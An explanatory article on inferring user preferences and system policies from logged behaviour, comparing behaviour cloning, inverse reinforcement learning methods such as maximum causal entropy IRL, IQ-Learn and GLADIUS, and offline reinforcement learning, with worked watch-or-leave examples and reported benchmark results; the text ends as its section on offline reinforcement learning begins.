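# Learning user models from logged behaviour with inverse and offline reinforcement learning

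## What a user model is and why it is learned from records

A user model predicts what a person will do, or describes what they want, in a given situation. Developers of apps, search engines, tutoring programs, cars and clinical software use these models to decide what a product should do next and to test changes before releasing them. Most of these products already record what people do with them. Two families of methods learn from these records without new trial and error on live users. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what a person seems to be pursuing, and offline reinforcement learning works out how a system should act.

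### A session in a video app

When a clip ends in a short-video app, the app offers another, and the viewer watches it or leaves. For each choice, the app records the time, the clips the viewer has already seen in this sitting, the clip on offer, the viewer's choice and what happened next. These records form a log, which is a fixed record of the situations people were in, the actions they took and what followed. One person's sequence of situations and actions, from opening the app to closing it, is a trajectory.

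Researchers usually describe such a session as a Markov decision process, which breaks a sequential choice problem into five parts. The states are the possible situations, such as late evening, eleven clips in, with a cookery clip on offer. The actions are watching and leaving. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after an action in the current one, so they describe which clip the app is likely to offer next. A reward function scores each state and action, and researchers interpret it as what the decision-maker is pursuing. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts now. The Markov property requires the state to contain everything from the past that affects what comes next. If a viewer's patience depends on the last six clips, a state that holds only the current clip does not meet this requirement.

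A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. To judge an action one needs its action value, written *Q*, which is the total discounted reward expected after taking the action in a state and following a given policy afterwards:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ · E[*Q*(*s′*, *a′*)]

Here *r* is the reward, γ the discount factor, *s′* the next state and *a′* the action the policy picks there. E is the average over the possible next states and actions.

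Suppose, for example, that a viewer gets a reward of 2 from a funny clip and −1 from a dull one, the app serves both kinds equally often, and leaving gives 0. A viewer who plans to watch everything gets an average of 0.5 per clip. With a discount factor of 0.9, all the clips from the next one onwards are worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, so watching a dull clip has an action value of −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. This is more than the 0 for leaving, so the viewer should stay. With a discount factor of 0.5, the later clips are worth only 1, so watching the dull clip has an action value of −1 + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, and the viewer should leave. The two viewers have the same tastes and differ only in how far ahead they look, but someone who saw only in the log that one stayed and the other left could wrongly conclude that the second dislikes dull clips more.

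Real logs need a good deal of processing before they fit this framework. In *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions*, Li and de Rijke (2017) started with about 21,000 sessions at the interactive displays of an archaeological museum. They kept 4,694 after dropping sessions that had no interactions or lacked the visitor's age or other needed details. They defined a visitor's state by the topic of the display (eight), the object's place in the order (three) and the time spent (three bands), which makes 72 states. An action was the topic the visitor turned to next. They estimated the transition probabilities by counting how often each state followed another. That gave them everything in a Markov decision process except the reward function, which they then inferred separately for children and adults.

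### The person as decision-maker, the person as environment

In the museum study, the visitor makes the decisions and the displays are the surroundings. Behaviour cloning and IRL both model the person this way. Behaviour cloning is supervised learning of a policy that copies the recorded actions, without inferring a reward. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, define its objective as finding the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest average log-probability, and they trace the approach to a 1988 self-driving system that learned to imitate human drivers. For the video app, a cloned policy can estimate, for example, what share of viewers kept watching when they got a cookery clip at 10.40 pm, eleven clips in. IRL looks for a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour. This requires an extra assumption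 about how preferences turn into choices, and many IRL methods also need the transition probabilities or a simulator that stands in for them.

When offline reinforcement learning is used to train a recommender or a tutor, the system is the agent and the user becomes part of its environment. In a video app, for example, the state is whatever data the app has about the viewer, the action is the clip it serves, and the company supplies the reward, perhaps minutes watched. The transition probabilities include how the viewer reacts to a clip. *Using Cognitive Models to Train Warm Start Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) describes this same setup. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines learning as "offline" when some earlier policy collected the log once and the new policy does not interact with the environment until training is over.

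| Method | Whose decisions | What the researcher supplies | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The person's | A log | A policy that copies the recorded actions |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The person's | A log and an assumption about how preferences produce choices | A reward function, and a policy that follows from it |
| Offline reinforcement learning | The system's | A log and a reward | A policy for the system |

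Cloning, IRL and offline reinforcement learning are easy to confuse because all three can start from the same file. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of how such methods model travel, gives the example of a driver who detours around a toll. Cloning predicts the driver's next turn. IRL looks for a reward that makes the detour probable. Offline reinforcement learning finds the route advice that best serves an objective the road operator has chosen, so the review calls it prescriptive, "not a model of observed preference". A recommender that maximises minutes watched likewise doesn't estimate whether anyone wanted to spend those minutes. It still contains a user model of a sort, because its action values depend on a forecast of how people will react.

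*Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives* (2020) first infers the user's reward from logged interactions by IRL, then optimises the system for that reward rather than one a designer wrote by hand. Errors in the inferred reward therefore limit how well the optimised system can serve the user.

### What it costs to learn on live people

Ordinary reinforcement learning is online, meaning that the system repeatedly acts, observes the result and adjusts its policy. It also has to explore. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, converges on the right action values only if it keeps trying every action in every state, including actions it currently rates as inferior. In a chess program, trying inferior actions only wastes computation, but Rawat and Rust quote a warning from Jiang and Xie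 (2024) that poor early decisions can have "serious consequences when people are part of the environment".

For the video app, the consequences are that viewers see dull clips and some do not come back. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, see the same risk in live tests of search engines and recommenders, where a poor trial version can leave users with a bad impression of the whole product. A tutoring program also gets feedback slowly. If a lesson order is judged by the end-of-term exam, the program gets only a few rounds of feedback a year, and pupils who had a bad order have already sat the exam by the time the program learns of it. In medicine, exploring can mean giving a patient a treatment that the current evidence ranks second. Levine and colleagues list online data collection as expensive in teaching, dangerous in driving, and both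 in healthcare.

The number of interactions needed for training matters even when nobody is harmed. *Bootstrapping Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) concerns interfaces that turn raw signals, such as brain signals, into movements of a prosthetic limb or assistive robot. Training such an interface on live feedback adapts it to the user but tends to take many interactions. The paper's method therefore learns from an existing log first and uses live sessions only for fine-tuning. Paid user studies do not avoid the problem either. Balog and Zhai point out that participants tire and learn, so each new round needs new people.

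Human-computer interaction researchers usually avoid these problems with a user simulator, a user model that runs in place of people to train or test a system. *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2016) describes how researchers make one, for instance to model a person searching a drop-down menu. They build an environment that approximates the real user's situation, write a reward function for it, and run a reinforcement learning algorithm there until its policy converges. That policy is the simulated user. *SIM2VR* (2024) lists typing, menu selection, multitasking and visual decision-making among the behaviours that researchers have modelled this way. Much of the work is based on computational rationality, the idea that people do about as well as their limits allow.

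*Thermodynamic Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) notes that a simulated user of this kind needs no human data in advance. Some versions put a virtual body with muscles into a physics engine, and these reproduce Fitts' law, which says that distant or small targets take longer to reach. The same paper adds that simulated users typically vary less than real people do. They can also take days to produce for a single analysis, a wait that *MyoInteract* (2026) aims to shorten with faster training.

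The more basic problem is that the researcher wrote the simulated user's reward. A simulated menu user pursues whatever its designer assumed real menu users pursue, so a system that does well with it has been shown to work only for users who fit those assumptions. Tests with real people can be small. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports that an earlier project, which trained AI assistants on simulated users, tested its method on only five participants.

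A log has roughly the opposite strengths. It records real people, with all their differences, and can cover a great many of them. For example, Rawat and Rust cite an IRL model of route choice fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. Researchers can also build simulators from logs. According to *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025), such simulators can predict very well but give little insight into why the simulated user acts as it does. No log records what would have happened otherwise, and this is the main reason learning from a fixed record goes wrong.

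### Where the methods came from

The oldest work comes from economics, where John Rust in 1987 extended models of a single choice to sequences of choices over time, so that economists could estimate preferences from records of what people did. In machine learning, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The two lines of work later turned out to share much of their mathematics. From about 2005, researchers called learning to act from fixed data "batch" reinforcement learning. The current name, "offline" reinforcement learning, dates from 2020, when Levine and colleagues published their tutorial and Tucker and Levine's *Tackling Open Challenges in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presented a shared set of test datasets and a new algorithm. Researchers were slow to apply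 these methods to product logs, and in 2017 Li and de Rijke still described applications of inverse reinforcement learning to interactive systems as relatively rare.

### Four demands on a user model

Rust's successors mostly want to know how people would respond to a new tax or rule, while much IRL research aims to build a machine that can do a job after watching someone do it. A model good enough for one purpose may be useless for another, so it helps to separate four demands on a model, each requiring more evidence than the one before.

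At a minimum, a user model should fit the log, meaning that it gives high probability to the choices people made. This is a weak requirement, since a lookup table with one entry for every line in the log would meet it but be useless for the next viewer who opens the app.

The model should also predict new records from the same setting, whether from other viewers or from next week's sessions, with the same kinds of clip and the same layout. Researchers test this by fitting the model to part of the log and scoring it on the rest. Many products need nothing more. Behaviour cloning is enough for an app that only has to preload the likely next clip, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that it is also enough for predicting a driver's next turn on a stable road network.

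Predicting behaviour after a change is harder. Suppose the app's designers want to insert a pause after the twentieth clip. No trajectory in the log contains a pause, so they need a counterfactual prediction, a forecast of behaviour under conditions absent from the log. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, with little variation over the years. Sales records from those years cannot show directly what a tax cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to compute behaviour under other rates. In their model, combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. This method assumes that preferences stay the same when conditions change, and a good match with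 sales under the old tax does not establish that they do.

How much harder this demand is to meet than the previous one depends on the log. If the tax had gone up and down over the years, a simple statistical summary of past behaviour might have been enough. Offline reinforcement learning usually has to meet this demand, even if the people applying it don't think of it that way, because a recommender that improves on the old one will offer sequences of clips that the old one rarely or never offered.

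Finally, a user model may be meant to describe what the person wants. This is hard to infer from a log because the same behaviour can have many explanations. Tran and colleagues list six for a driver who avoids a tolled road: dislike of the price, a school deadline, no access to a vehicle, incomplete information, a gap in the GPS trace, or congestion caused by other drivers. A sufficiently flexible reward function can fit all six cases, making each look like a preference. Similarly, if someone watches forty clips after midnight, the log fits a high reward for watching another, but the next day that person may say they hadn't wanted to keep watching.

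The museum study shows how easily such readings can go beyond the data. Li and de Rijke found a higher weight on the topic "death" for children than for adults (0.65 against 0.13) and suggested that children are more curious about scary things. But the children's weights were higher on seven of the eight topics, and "death" ranked only sixth among the children's weights and seventh among the adults'. The children may have been curious, but they may also have been following a parent or going to whichever display was free. The log would look the same in each case, so to choose between these explanations, a researcher has to ask the visitors or test the method on simulated visitors whose wants are known in advance.

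## Inferring rewards from recorded choices

To infer people's preferences from a log of their choices, a researcher must first assume how someone with given preferences would choose. The researcher can then try a set of preferences, compute the log they would be expected to produce, compare it with the real one, and adjust the preferences. Most current inverse reinforcement learning methods make the same assumption about choice, which economists had reached independently.

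### From rewards to choice probabilities

A viewer who always took the action with the highest value would do the same thing every time they were in the same state. Real viewers don't. Offered much the same clip at much the same hour, someone watches on Monday and leaves on Tuesday, and a model that gives leaving a probability of zero cannot explain Tuesday at all. The softmax choice rule avoids this by letting the probability of an action rise exponentially with its value:

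π(*a* | *s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *b*))

Here π is the policy, and the sum covers every action *b* open to the person in state *s*. The probabilities depend only on the differences between action values. If watching and leaving have equal values, the viewer does each half the time. If the value of watching is higher by 1, the odds of watching are about 2.7 to 1.

Someone who chooses this way now will choose this way again in the next state, so the value of reaching a state has to allow for it. That value turns out to be a logarithm:

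*V*(*s*) = ln Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*))

This is a smoothed version of the best action's value. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) shows that it is never below the highest action value and never exceeds it by more than the logarithm of the number of actions. For instance, when watching and leaving are both worth 0, the state is worth ln 2, or about 0.69. It seems odd that a choice between two worthless options is worth anything, and this extra value affects the rewards that the method infers.

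Putting *V* into the definition of an action value gives the soft Bellman equation:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ · E[*V*(*s′*)]

Since *V* depends on *Q*, *Q* appears on both sides of the equation. One solves it by guessing *Q*, computing the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. Kang proves that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so every starting guess leads to the same answer. A reward function, a discount factor and a set of transition probabilities therefore determine exactly one policy.

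### Matching the log

In the simplest version the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as whether the clip is funny, how long it lasts and whether it is past midnight. The researcher chooses the features and the algorithm finds the weights, written θ. For any trial weights, one can solve the soft Bellman equation, obtain the policy and see how probable it makes the recorded choices. The measure of fit is the log-likelihood:

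*L*(θ) = average over trajectories of Σ γ*ᵗ* ln π(*aₜ* | *sₜ*)

Here *sₜ* and *aₜ* are the state and action at step *t*, and π is the policy that the weights imply. The factor γ*ᵗ* gives later choices less weight, which keeps the next formula simple. The transition probabilities do not appear because they do not depend on the weights, but computing the policy still requires them.

The gradient of *L* shows how the fit changes as each weight changes. For a reward of this form it is a subtraction:

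gradient = recorded feature totals − feature totals under the model's policy

The gradient for each feature's weight is the difference between the feature's average discounted total per trajectory in the log and the total the model predicts. If the viewers in the log watched more funny clips than the model predicts, the weight on funniness goes up, and if they watched fewer, it goes down. Once all the totals match, the gradient is zero and the fit is complete.

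Rawat and Rust describe the standard algorithm as a cycle. A backward pass solves the soft Bellman equation using the current reward weights. A forward pass then calculates how often the resulting policy would visit each state, which gives the policy's expected feature totals. The algorithm subtracts these from the feature totals in the recorded behaviour, moves the weights in the direction of the difference, and repeats.

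Ziebart and colleagues, who published this algorithm in 2010, derived it without assuming the softmax rule. Many policies would reproduce the recorded feature totals, so they chose the most random one, following the physicist Edwin Jaynes's principle that a model should include no assumptions beyond the data. The solution is the softmax policy, and the weights θ are the multipliers that enforce the match with the recorded totals. The method is therefore called maximum causal entropy IRL. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and "causal" means that only the randomness in the person's choices counts. A 2008 version also counted randomness in the environment, which, as Rawat and Rust explain, biased the model towards risky actions wherever outcomes were uncertain.

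### The economists' account of the same formula

In the economists' version, called dynamic discrete choice, people always take the best action rather than choosing at random, but they know things that the researcher does not. The viewer who left on Tuesday may have been tired, or the phone may have rung. Rust's 1987 model represents these unrecorded factors by adding a shock ε(*a*) to the reward of each action. The shock is drawn anew at every choice, and the person sees it, but it is not in the log.

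If the shocks are independent, average zero and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail, the softmax formula gives the exact probability that action *a* has the highest *Q*(*s*, *a*) + ε(*a*). The expected value of that maximum is ln Σ exp(*Q*). In the entropy version, the person picks probabilities *q* to maximise the average action value plus the entropy −Σ *q* ln *q*. Setting the derivative to zero makes each probability proportional to exp(*Q*), and the maximum is again ln Σ exp(*Q*).

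Both accounts therefore lead to the same soft Bellman equation. Since that equation has only one solution, Kang concludes that a given reward and discount factor produce the same policy and trajectory distribution under either account. A log of states and actions, however long, cannot show which account is correct.

Explanations for the randomness in people's choices differ in what they imply about people. Economists attribute it to shocks, which are influences on a choice that the person knows about but the researcher can't observe. The entropy account, taken literally, means that people gain something from being unpredictable, and Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy. They mention a partial defence by Matějka and McKay, in which entropy represents the effort of learning about the options, but it covers only single choices, not sequences.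 Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 Bayesian version of IRL treats departures from the best action as errors. The distinction matters for product design. If the shocks are real, a viewer who leaves after a clip they usually enjoy has good reason to go, but if leaving is an error, the app might help the viewer by discouraging it.

### A clip that viewers watch 80% of the time

A simplified version of the video app illustrates the fitting. At each choice, the viewer either leaves, which gives a reward of 0 and ends the session, or watches a clip, which gives a reward of *r* and leads to the same choice with another clip. In the log, viewers chose to watch 80% of the time, and the task is to find *r*.

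The odds of watching are 4 to 1, so under the softmax rule watching must be worth ln 4 = 1.386 more than leaving. Since leaving is worth 0, the value of watching is 1.386. The value of the state is ln(4 + 1) = ln 5 = 1.609. The soft Bellman equation for watching then reads

1.386 = *r* + γ × 1.609

With a discount factor of 0.9, *r* = 1.386 − 0.9 × 1.609 = −0.06. With a discount factor of 0, where the viewer ignores everything after the current clip, *r* = 1.386. The sign of *r* changes at a discount factor of about 0.86.

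The assumptions imply a negative reward for watching, even though people watch 80% of the time, because watching keeps the session open and leaving ends it for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, the chance to choose again is worth 0.9 × 1.609 = 1.448 to the viewer. This is slightly more than the 1.386 needed to explain the watching, so the reward for the clip itself must be about −0.06.

The future is worth 1.609, even though every clip has a negative reward and leaving has zero reward, because the viewer benefits from choosing between random shocks. At each choice, the model's viewer receives a new shock for watching and another for leaving, and takes the action with the higher total value, including its shock. For someone who watches 80% of the time, the shock attached to the chosen action averages 0.50, which is also the entropy of an 80–20 split. Subtracting 0.8 × 0.06 for the clips'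 negative reward leaves 0.45 per choice. The viewer reaches the next choice with probability 0.8 and discounts it by 0.9, so the future is worth 0.45 / (1 − 0.72), or 1.61.

In the economists' terms, this viewer stays because the next clip might arrive at a moment when they feel like watching. That explanation is believable for a video app, but it does not come from the log. The researcher supplied the discount factor and the assumed distribution of the shocks, which together determine the size of the effect. The two fitted rewards also lead to different forecasts, even though both reproduce the 80% exactly.

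Following the gradient gives the same answer more slowly. With a starting value of *r* = 0, a discount factor of 0.9 and a count of clips watched as the only feature, the soft Bellman equation predicts watching 83.5% of the time, which makes a discounted total of 3.36 clips per session. The recorded total is 0.8 / (1 − 0.72) = 2.86. The gradient is therefore 2.86 − 3.36 = −0.50, and *r* falls until it reaches −0.06.

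### Why the classic algorithms need an environment

In this example, the next state is always either the same choice or the end of the session. In a real app, the next state depends on what the recommender serves, how late it is and what the viewer has already seen. The standard algorithm needs the transition probabilities to average over possible next states in the backward pass and to work out where the model's policy would lead in the forward pass. Ziebart and colleagues' version requires a complete list of states and known transition probabilities.

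Economists have usually estimated the transition probabilities from the log and then treated them as known. Rust's own algorithm, the nested fixed point, solves the soft Bellman equation again for every trial set of weights. This is easy with the 72 states that Li and de Rijke defined for their museum. But according to Rawat and Rust, the computation needed for each step of the fast solver grows with the cube of the number of states, and ten variables with 20 possible values each produce about ten trillion states.

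When nobody can write down the transition probabilities, a program can learn by acting in the environment or in a simulator. Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, does this. It trains a classifier to distinguish recorded transitions from transitions that the current policy generates, then trains the policy to produce transitions that the classifier takes for recorded ones, and alternates between the two. The classifier works from a score with two parts:

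score = *g*(*s*) + γ*h*(*s′*) − *h*(*s*)

The function *g* is meant to be the reward, and the terms in *h*, called shaping terms, are meant to absorb the part of an action's appeal that comes from the states it leads to. Fu and colleagues wanted a reward that stayed useful after the environment changed. In their best-known test, they trained a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. A policy from an earlier adversarial method that learns no separate reward failed completely. With the reward from adversarial IRL, the robot learned a new way to crawl.

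Kang shows that this result depends heavily on the setting. Even when training succeeds perfectly, the full score equals only the logarithm of the probability of the recorded action, which anyone could estimate by counting choices. Splitting it correctly into *g* and *h* requires, among other conditions, that each action has a certain outcome and that the reward depends only on the state. In the video app, a reward that depends only on the state would be the same for watching and leaving in any given situation, which is hardly plausible. Rawat and Rust describe one way round this, in a model of readers of serialised fiction that lets the reward depend on the action and fixes the reward for quitting at 0, much as the watch-or-leave example does.

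Adversarial training also requires running the policy in an environment. For a model of app users, that means either exposing live viewers to an unfinished recommender or already having a good simulator of what the app does next. Offline methods can use only the transitions in the log.

### Learning the environment first

One solution is to build the missing simulator from the log. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a version called Offline ML-IRL, where ML stands for maximum likelihood. It uses recorded transitions, which may come from anyone, and trajectories from the person or expert whose reward we want to infer.

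1. Train several neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, each giving a best guess and a margin of uncertainty. Together they form the world model.
2. Compute a penalty for every state and action that grows with the networks' uncertainty, and add it to the reward, so that the policy has a reason to keep away from situations the log hardly covers.
3. With the current reward and the penalty, improve the policy by one step inside the world model.
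4. Take one recorded expert trajectory and one trajectory that the policy generates in the world model, and move the reward weights by the difference between them, as in the gradient above.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

Alternating single steps avoids solving for the best policy at every trial reward. The penalty is a form of the conservatism about unseen actions common in offline reinforcement learning.

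Zeng and colleagues assume that the expert chooses by the softmax rule and that the recorded transitions cover the states and actions the expert visits. The transitions don't have to cover anything else, which makes the method more practical because a log of ordinary use can never contain every possible situation. They prove that the procedure finds the best-fitting reward when the reward is a weighted sum of features. For a neural-network reward, they prove only that the procedure converges to a point where the gradient is close to zero.

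Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, the hopper, the half-cheetah and the walker, using transition data from D4RL, a shared collection of datasets that Tucker and Levine presented in 2020. Each training run used 5,000 expert demonstrations, without access to the simulator or the true reward. They then ran the learned policy in the simulator and averaged its score over six random seeds. With the transition data that best covered the expert's behaviour, the half-cheetah scored 11,231, against 12,175 for the expert and 4,472 for behaviour cloning. The walker scored 4,201 against the expert's 5,384, so the paper's summary that the method can "nearly match the expert performance" fits the hopper and the half-cheetah better than the walker.

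Offline ML-IRL came first in six of the nine combinations of robot and dataset, but never on the hopper. On one hopper dataset it scored 2,453, compared with 2,801 for cloning and 3,073 for the best rival. These scores also measure how well the policy performs, and a policy can do well with an inaccurate reward. Zeng and colleagues tested the reward more directly by using the reward learned from one dataset to score the transitions in another, then training a new policy on the scored transitions with offline reinforcement learning. This policy performed about as well as one trained by running the whole method on the second dataset.

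### Fitting action values directly

The other way to avoid a simulator starts from the observation that the action values already contain everything else. Given *Q*, the softmax rule gives the policy, and rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives the reward, *r* = *Q* − γE[*V*(*s′*)]. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, therefore train a single network for *Q*, where earlier methods search for a reward and a policy together. They choose *Q* to maximise

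average over the log of φ(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − γE[*V*(*s′*)]) − (1 − γ) × average *V* at the start of a trajectory

The expression inside φ is the reward that *Q* implies, so the first term favours a high implied reward for recorded choices. The second term removes the need to simulate the policy, because the discounted differences between the values of successive states cancel along any trajectory, leaving only the value of the starting state, and the log contains the starting states. Training draws recorded transitions, uses the recorded next state in place of the average over next states, and adjusts *Q*. Garg and colleagues show that the objective has a single peak, so the method avoids the instability of adversarial training, which trains a classifier and a policy against each other.

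The function φ stops the implied rewards from growing without limit, for instance by subtracting a multiple of their square. It also determines which of the many rewards that fit the recorded choices IQ-Learn returns, by favouring small or smooth ones. If φ left the rewards unchanged, the objective would reduce to the log-probability of the recorded choices, which is what behaviour cloning maximises, and would favour none of the rewards that fit. Favouring small or smooth rewards requires no knowledge of what the person values, but there is no guarantee that the person's real reward is the small or smooth one.

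Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, also learn action values from the log, but they use outside information to determine the reward. Their method, GLADIUS, assumes that every state has an anchor action whose reward the researcher knows. In the watch-or-leave example, the anchor is leaving, which has a reward of 0. *Q* must match the recorded choices and satisfy the soft Bellman equation at the anchor action. Together, these requirements determine the values of all the other actions.

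Checking the Bellman equation from a log is awkward. The equation involves an average over possible next states, whereas the log shows one next state for each choice. Squaring the mismatch for that one state adds a term equal to γ² times the variance of *V*(*s′*), and more data does not remove it. A method that ignored the problem would be drawn towards action values that make all next states look alike. GLADIUS deals with it by training a second network to predict the average of *V*(*s′*). Each round has two updates:

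- The second network moves closer to the values of the recorded next states.
- The *Q* network moves to raise the probability of the recorded choices and to lower the squared Bellman mismatch at anchor actions, after subtracting the estimated variance.

The reward is then *Q* minus γ times the second network's prediction. Kang and colleagues prove that the estimate converges on the true action values, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records. The proof requires the softmax rule, a known discount factor, correct anchor rewards and networks flexible enough to represent the true functions, and it covers only states that people in the log reach. Rawat and Rust warn that the anchor assumption is "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor reward makes the other rewards wrong without worsening the model's fit to the data.

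The main test uses the problem from Rust's 1987 paper, in which a bus company manager decides each period whether to maintain or replace an engine. In the simulation, maintenance costs 1 for each unit of mileage, replacement costs 5, and mileage runs from 1 to 20. Kang and colleagues generated 100 decisions per bus from these known costs and measured the average percentage error in each method's estimated rewards.

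| Buses in the log | Nested fixed point | GLADIUS | IQ-Learn | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62% | 3.44% | 114.13% | 80.55% |
| 1,000 | 0.71% | 0.52% | 112.98% | 72.17% |
| 5,000 | 0.40% | 0.12% | 119.18% | 46.45% |

GLADIUS did better than Rust's nested fixed point, which is surprising because only the nested fixed point was given the exact transition probabilities and the fact that costs were linear in mileage. Kang and colleagues attribute this to how the test weights errors. The error measure counts each state as often as it occurs in the log, where most engines had low mileage, and GLADIUS was more accurate at low mileage. The nested fixed point was more accurate where records were scarce. For example, no bus in one log of 1,000 had a maintenance decision at mileage 10, where the true reward is −10. GLADIUS estimated −9.36 and the nested fixed point −10.12. GLADIUS's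 neural network had no data to fit at that mileage, while the nested fixed point's linear cost function extrapolated correctly because the true costs were linear.

IQ-Learn's errors of over 100% are compatible with Garg and colleagues' finding that its rewards correlate strongly with the true ones on standard benchmarks, because a correlation ignores the overall level and scale of the rewards. IQ-Learn's objective also lacks an anchor, which gives GLADIUS additional information. The comparison shows that IQ-Learn's rewards should not be read as amounts, for instance to estimate how large a price cut it would take to change someone's mind.

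GLADIUS also worked well with irrelevant data. In a test with 1,000 buses, Kang and colleagues added 100 meaningless variables to each state. The error of GLADIUS rose to 11.35%, while the errors of IQ-Learn and cloning were around 300%. This is useful because app logs typically contain many irrelevant variables. However, the added variables were pure noise, while those in real logs tend to be correlated with relevant ones.

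Kang and colleagues also compared how well the methods copy behaviour, using a lunar-landing game in which an already trained program supplied the demonstrations. Each score is a method's average reward over 100 test episodes, as a percentage of that program's average over 1,000 episodes. With one demonstration, IQ-Learn scored 84%, cloning 103% and GLADIUS 107%. With seven, they scored 105%, 106% and 101% respectively. Scores varied by ten points or more from episode to episode, so the small gaps mean little. Kang and colleagues write that cloning consistently did best, as their theory predicts for a task where no reward is needed, but GLADIUS is ahead in their table with one and with three demonstrations. IQ-Learn can also be hard to train. Zeng and colleagues left it out of their robot results because its performance was unstable, although Garg and colleagues present stable training as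 one of its strengths.

### Classification, then regression

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates the two jobs that GLADIUS does together. It starts by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its probability in the recorded data. With this reward, the softmax model reproduces the recorded choices perfectly, and the value of every state is zero. The reward is useless as a description of what people want, since it only restates what they did. But every other reward that fits the data differs from it by an adjustment that depends on the states, and an anchor is enough to determine that adjustment.

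The method first trains an ordinary classifier to predict the recorded action from the state, and takes the logarithm of its probabilities. For each action, it then computes the discounted sum of these logarithms if the person took that action now and the anchor action from the next state onwards. It estimates this sum with a series of regressions, each using the previous one's predictions for the next state as part of its target. The reward of an action is its sum minus the anchor action's sum, plus the anchor action's known reward.

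In the watch-or-leave example, the logarithms are ln 0.8 = −0.223 for watching and ln 0.2 = −1.609 for leaving. Leaving ends the session, so its total is −1.609. Watching and then leaving at the next choice gives −0.223 + 0.9 × (−1.609) = −1.672. The difference is −0.06, the same reward as before, calculated without solving for the viewer's best policy.

Since the two stages are standard classification and regression tasks, a team can use software it already has. The anchor can be a single action with a known reward or, more generally, the average reward in each state over some fixed mix of actions. A separate dataset can supply this average. In medicine, for example, records of how patients fared under standard care could do so even if they omit which treatment each patient had. The method assumes that every action has some chance of occurring in every state and that the log covers the anchor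 well. Actions that people almost never take cause problems because the logarithm of a near-zero probability is large in magnitude and unstable.

The paper's simulations, in which the true reward is known, compare the method with DeepPQR, an earlier anchor-based method by Geng and colleagues. Both methods received the same estimated policy, and the results are averages over 100 random seeds. With 200 trajectories and an anchor action that occurred in 16% of the records, the mean squared error in the reward was 0.91 for the new method and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common anchor, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70, with overlapping confidence intervals. The new method has an advantage because it uses transitions for all actions, whereas DeepPQR learns its anchor values only from transitions for the anchor action. The advantage therefore grows with the number of actions.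 At 40 actions, DeepPQR's error was above 4 and the new method's was below 0.5.

### A range of rewards instead of one

All these methods return a single reward function, and a single number such as −0.06 doesn't show whether it was estimated from ten choices or ten thousand. Bayesian IRL instead returns a probability distribution over rewards. In Ramachandran and Amir's version, the researcher starts with a prior distribution describing which rewards seem plausible, uses the softmax rule to compute the probability of the log under each reward, and combines the two into a posterior distribution. A computer then samples rewards from the posterior. Rawat and Rust point out that the original version is inconsistent, because it computes action values as if the person will choose perfectly in future but uses a choice rule in which they choose imperfectly now.

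With the soft Bellman equation, the watch-or-leave example can show how more logged choices narrow the estimate of the reward. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and, before seeing the log, we consider every probability of watching from 0 to 100% equally likely. If the log has ten independent choices and eight are to watch, the reward lies between −0.66 and 0.22 with 95% probability, so it could be positive or negative. If the log has 1,000 independent choices and 800 are to watch, the 95% range narrows to between −0.11 and −0.02.

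Sampling is slow when each candidate reward requires solving the decision problem again. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) replaces sampling with two neural networks trained together on the log alone. One estimates the average and spread of the reward for each state and action. The other is trained to give action values that make the recorded choices probable. The training objective links them by requiring the difference between an action's value and the discounted value of the next recorded action to be plausible under the reward distribution. It also keeps that distribution close to the prior. In tests on simple control simulations and medical records, the method's policies performed about as well as those of methods built only for offline imitation.

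The spread in such a posterior reflects how much data there is, given the assumptions. It includes doubt about the assumptions only if the researcher puts that doubt in the prior. In the example, a million logged choices would shrink the range almost to a point, around −0.06 if the researcher had set the discount factor to 0.9 and around 1.386 if the researcher had set it to 0.

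## Learning from a fixed record with offline reinforcement learning

An inferred reward only assigns scores, but offline reinforcement learning can use it to produce a policy that chooses actions. It could do the same with any other reward, so the policy is a recommendation about what to do and does not describe what people do.

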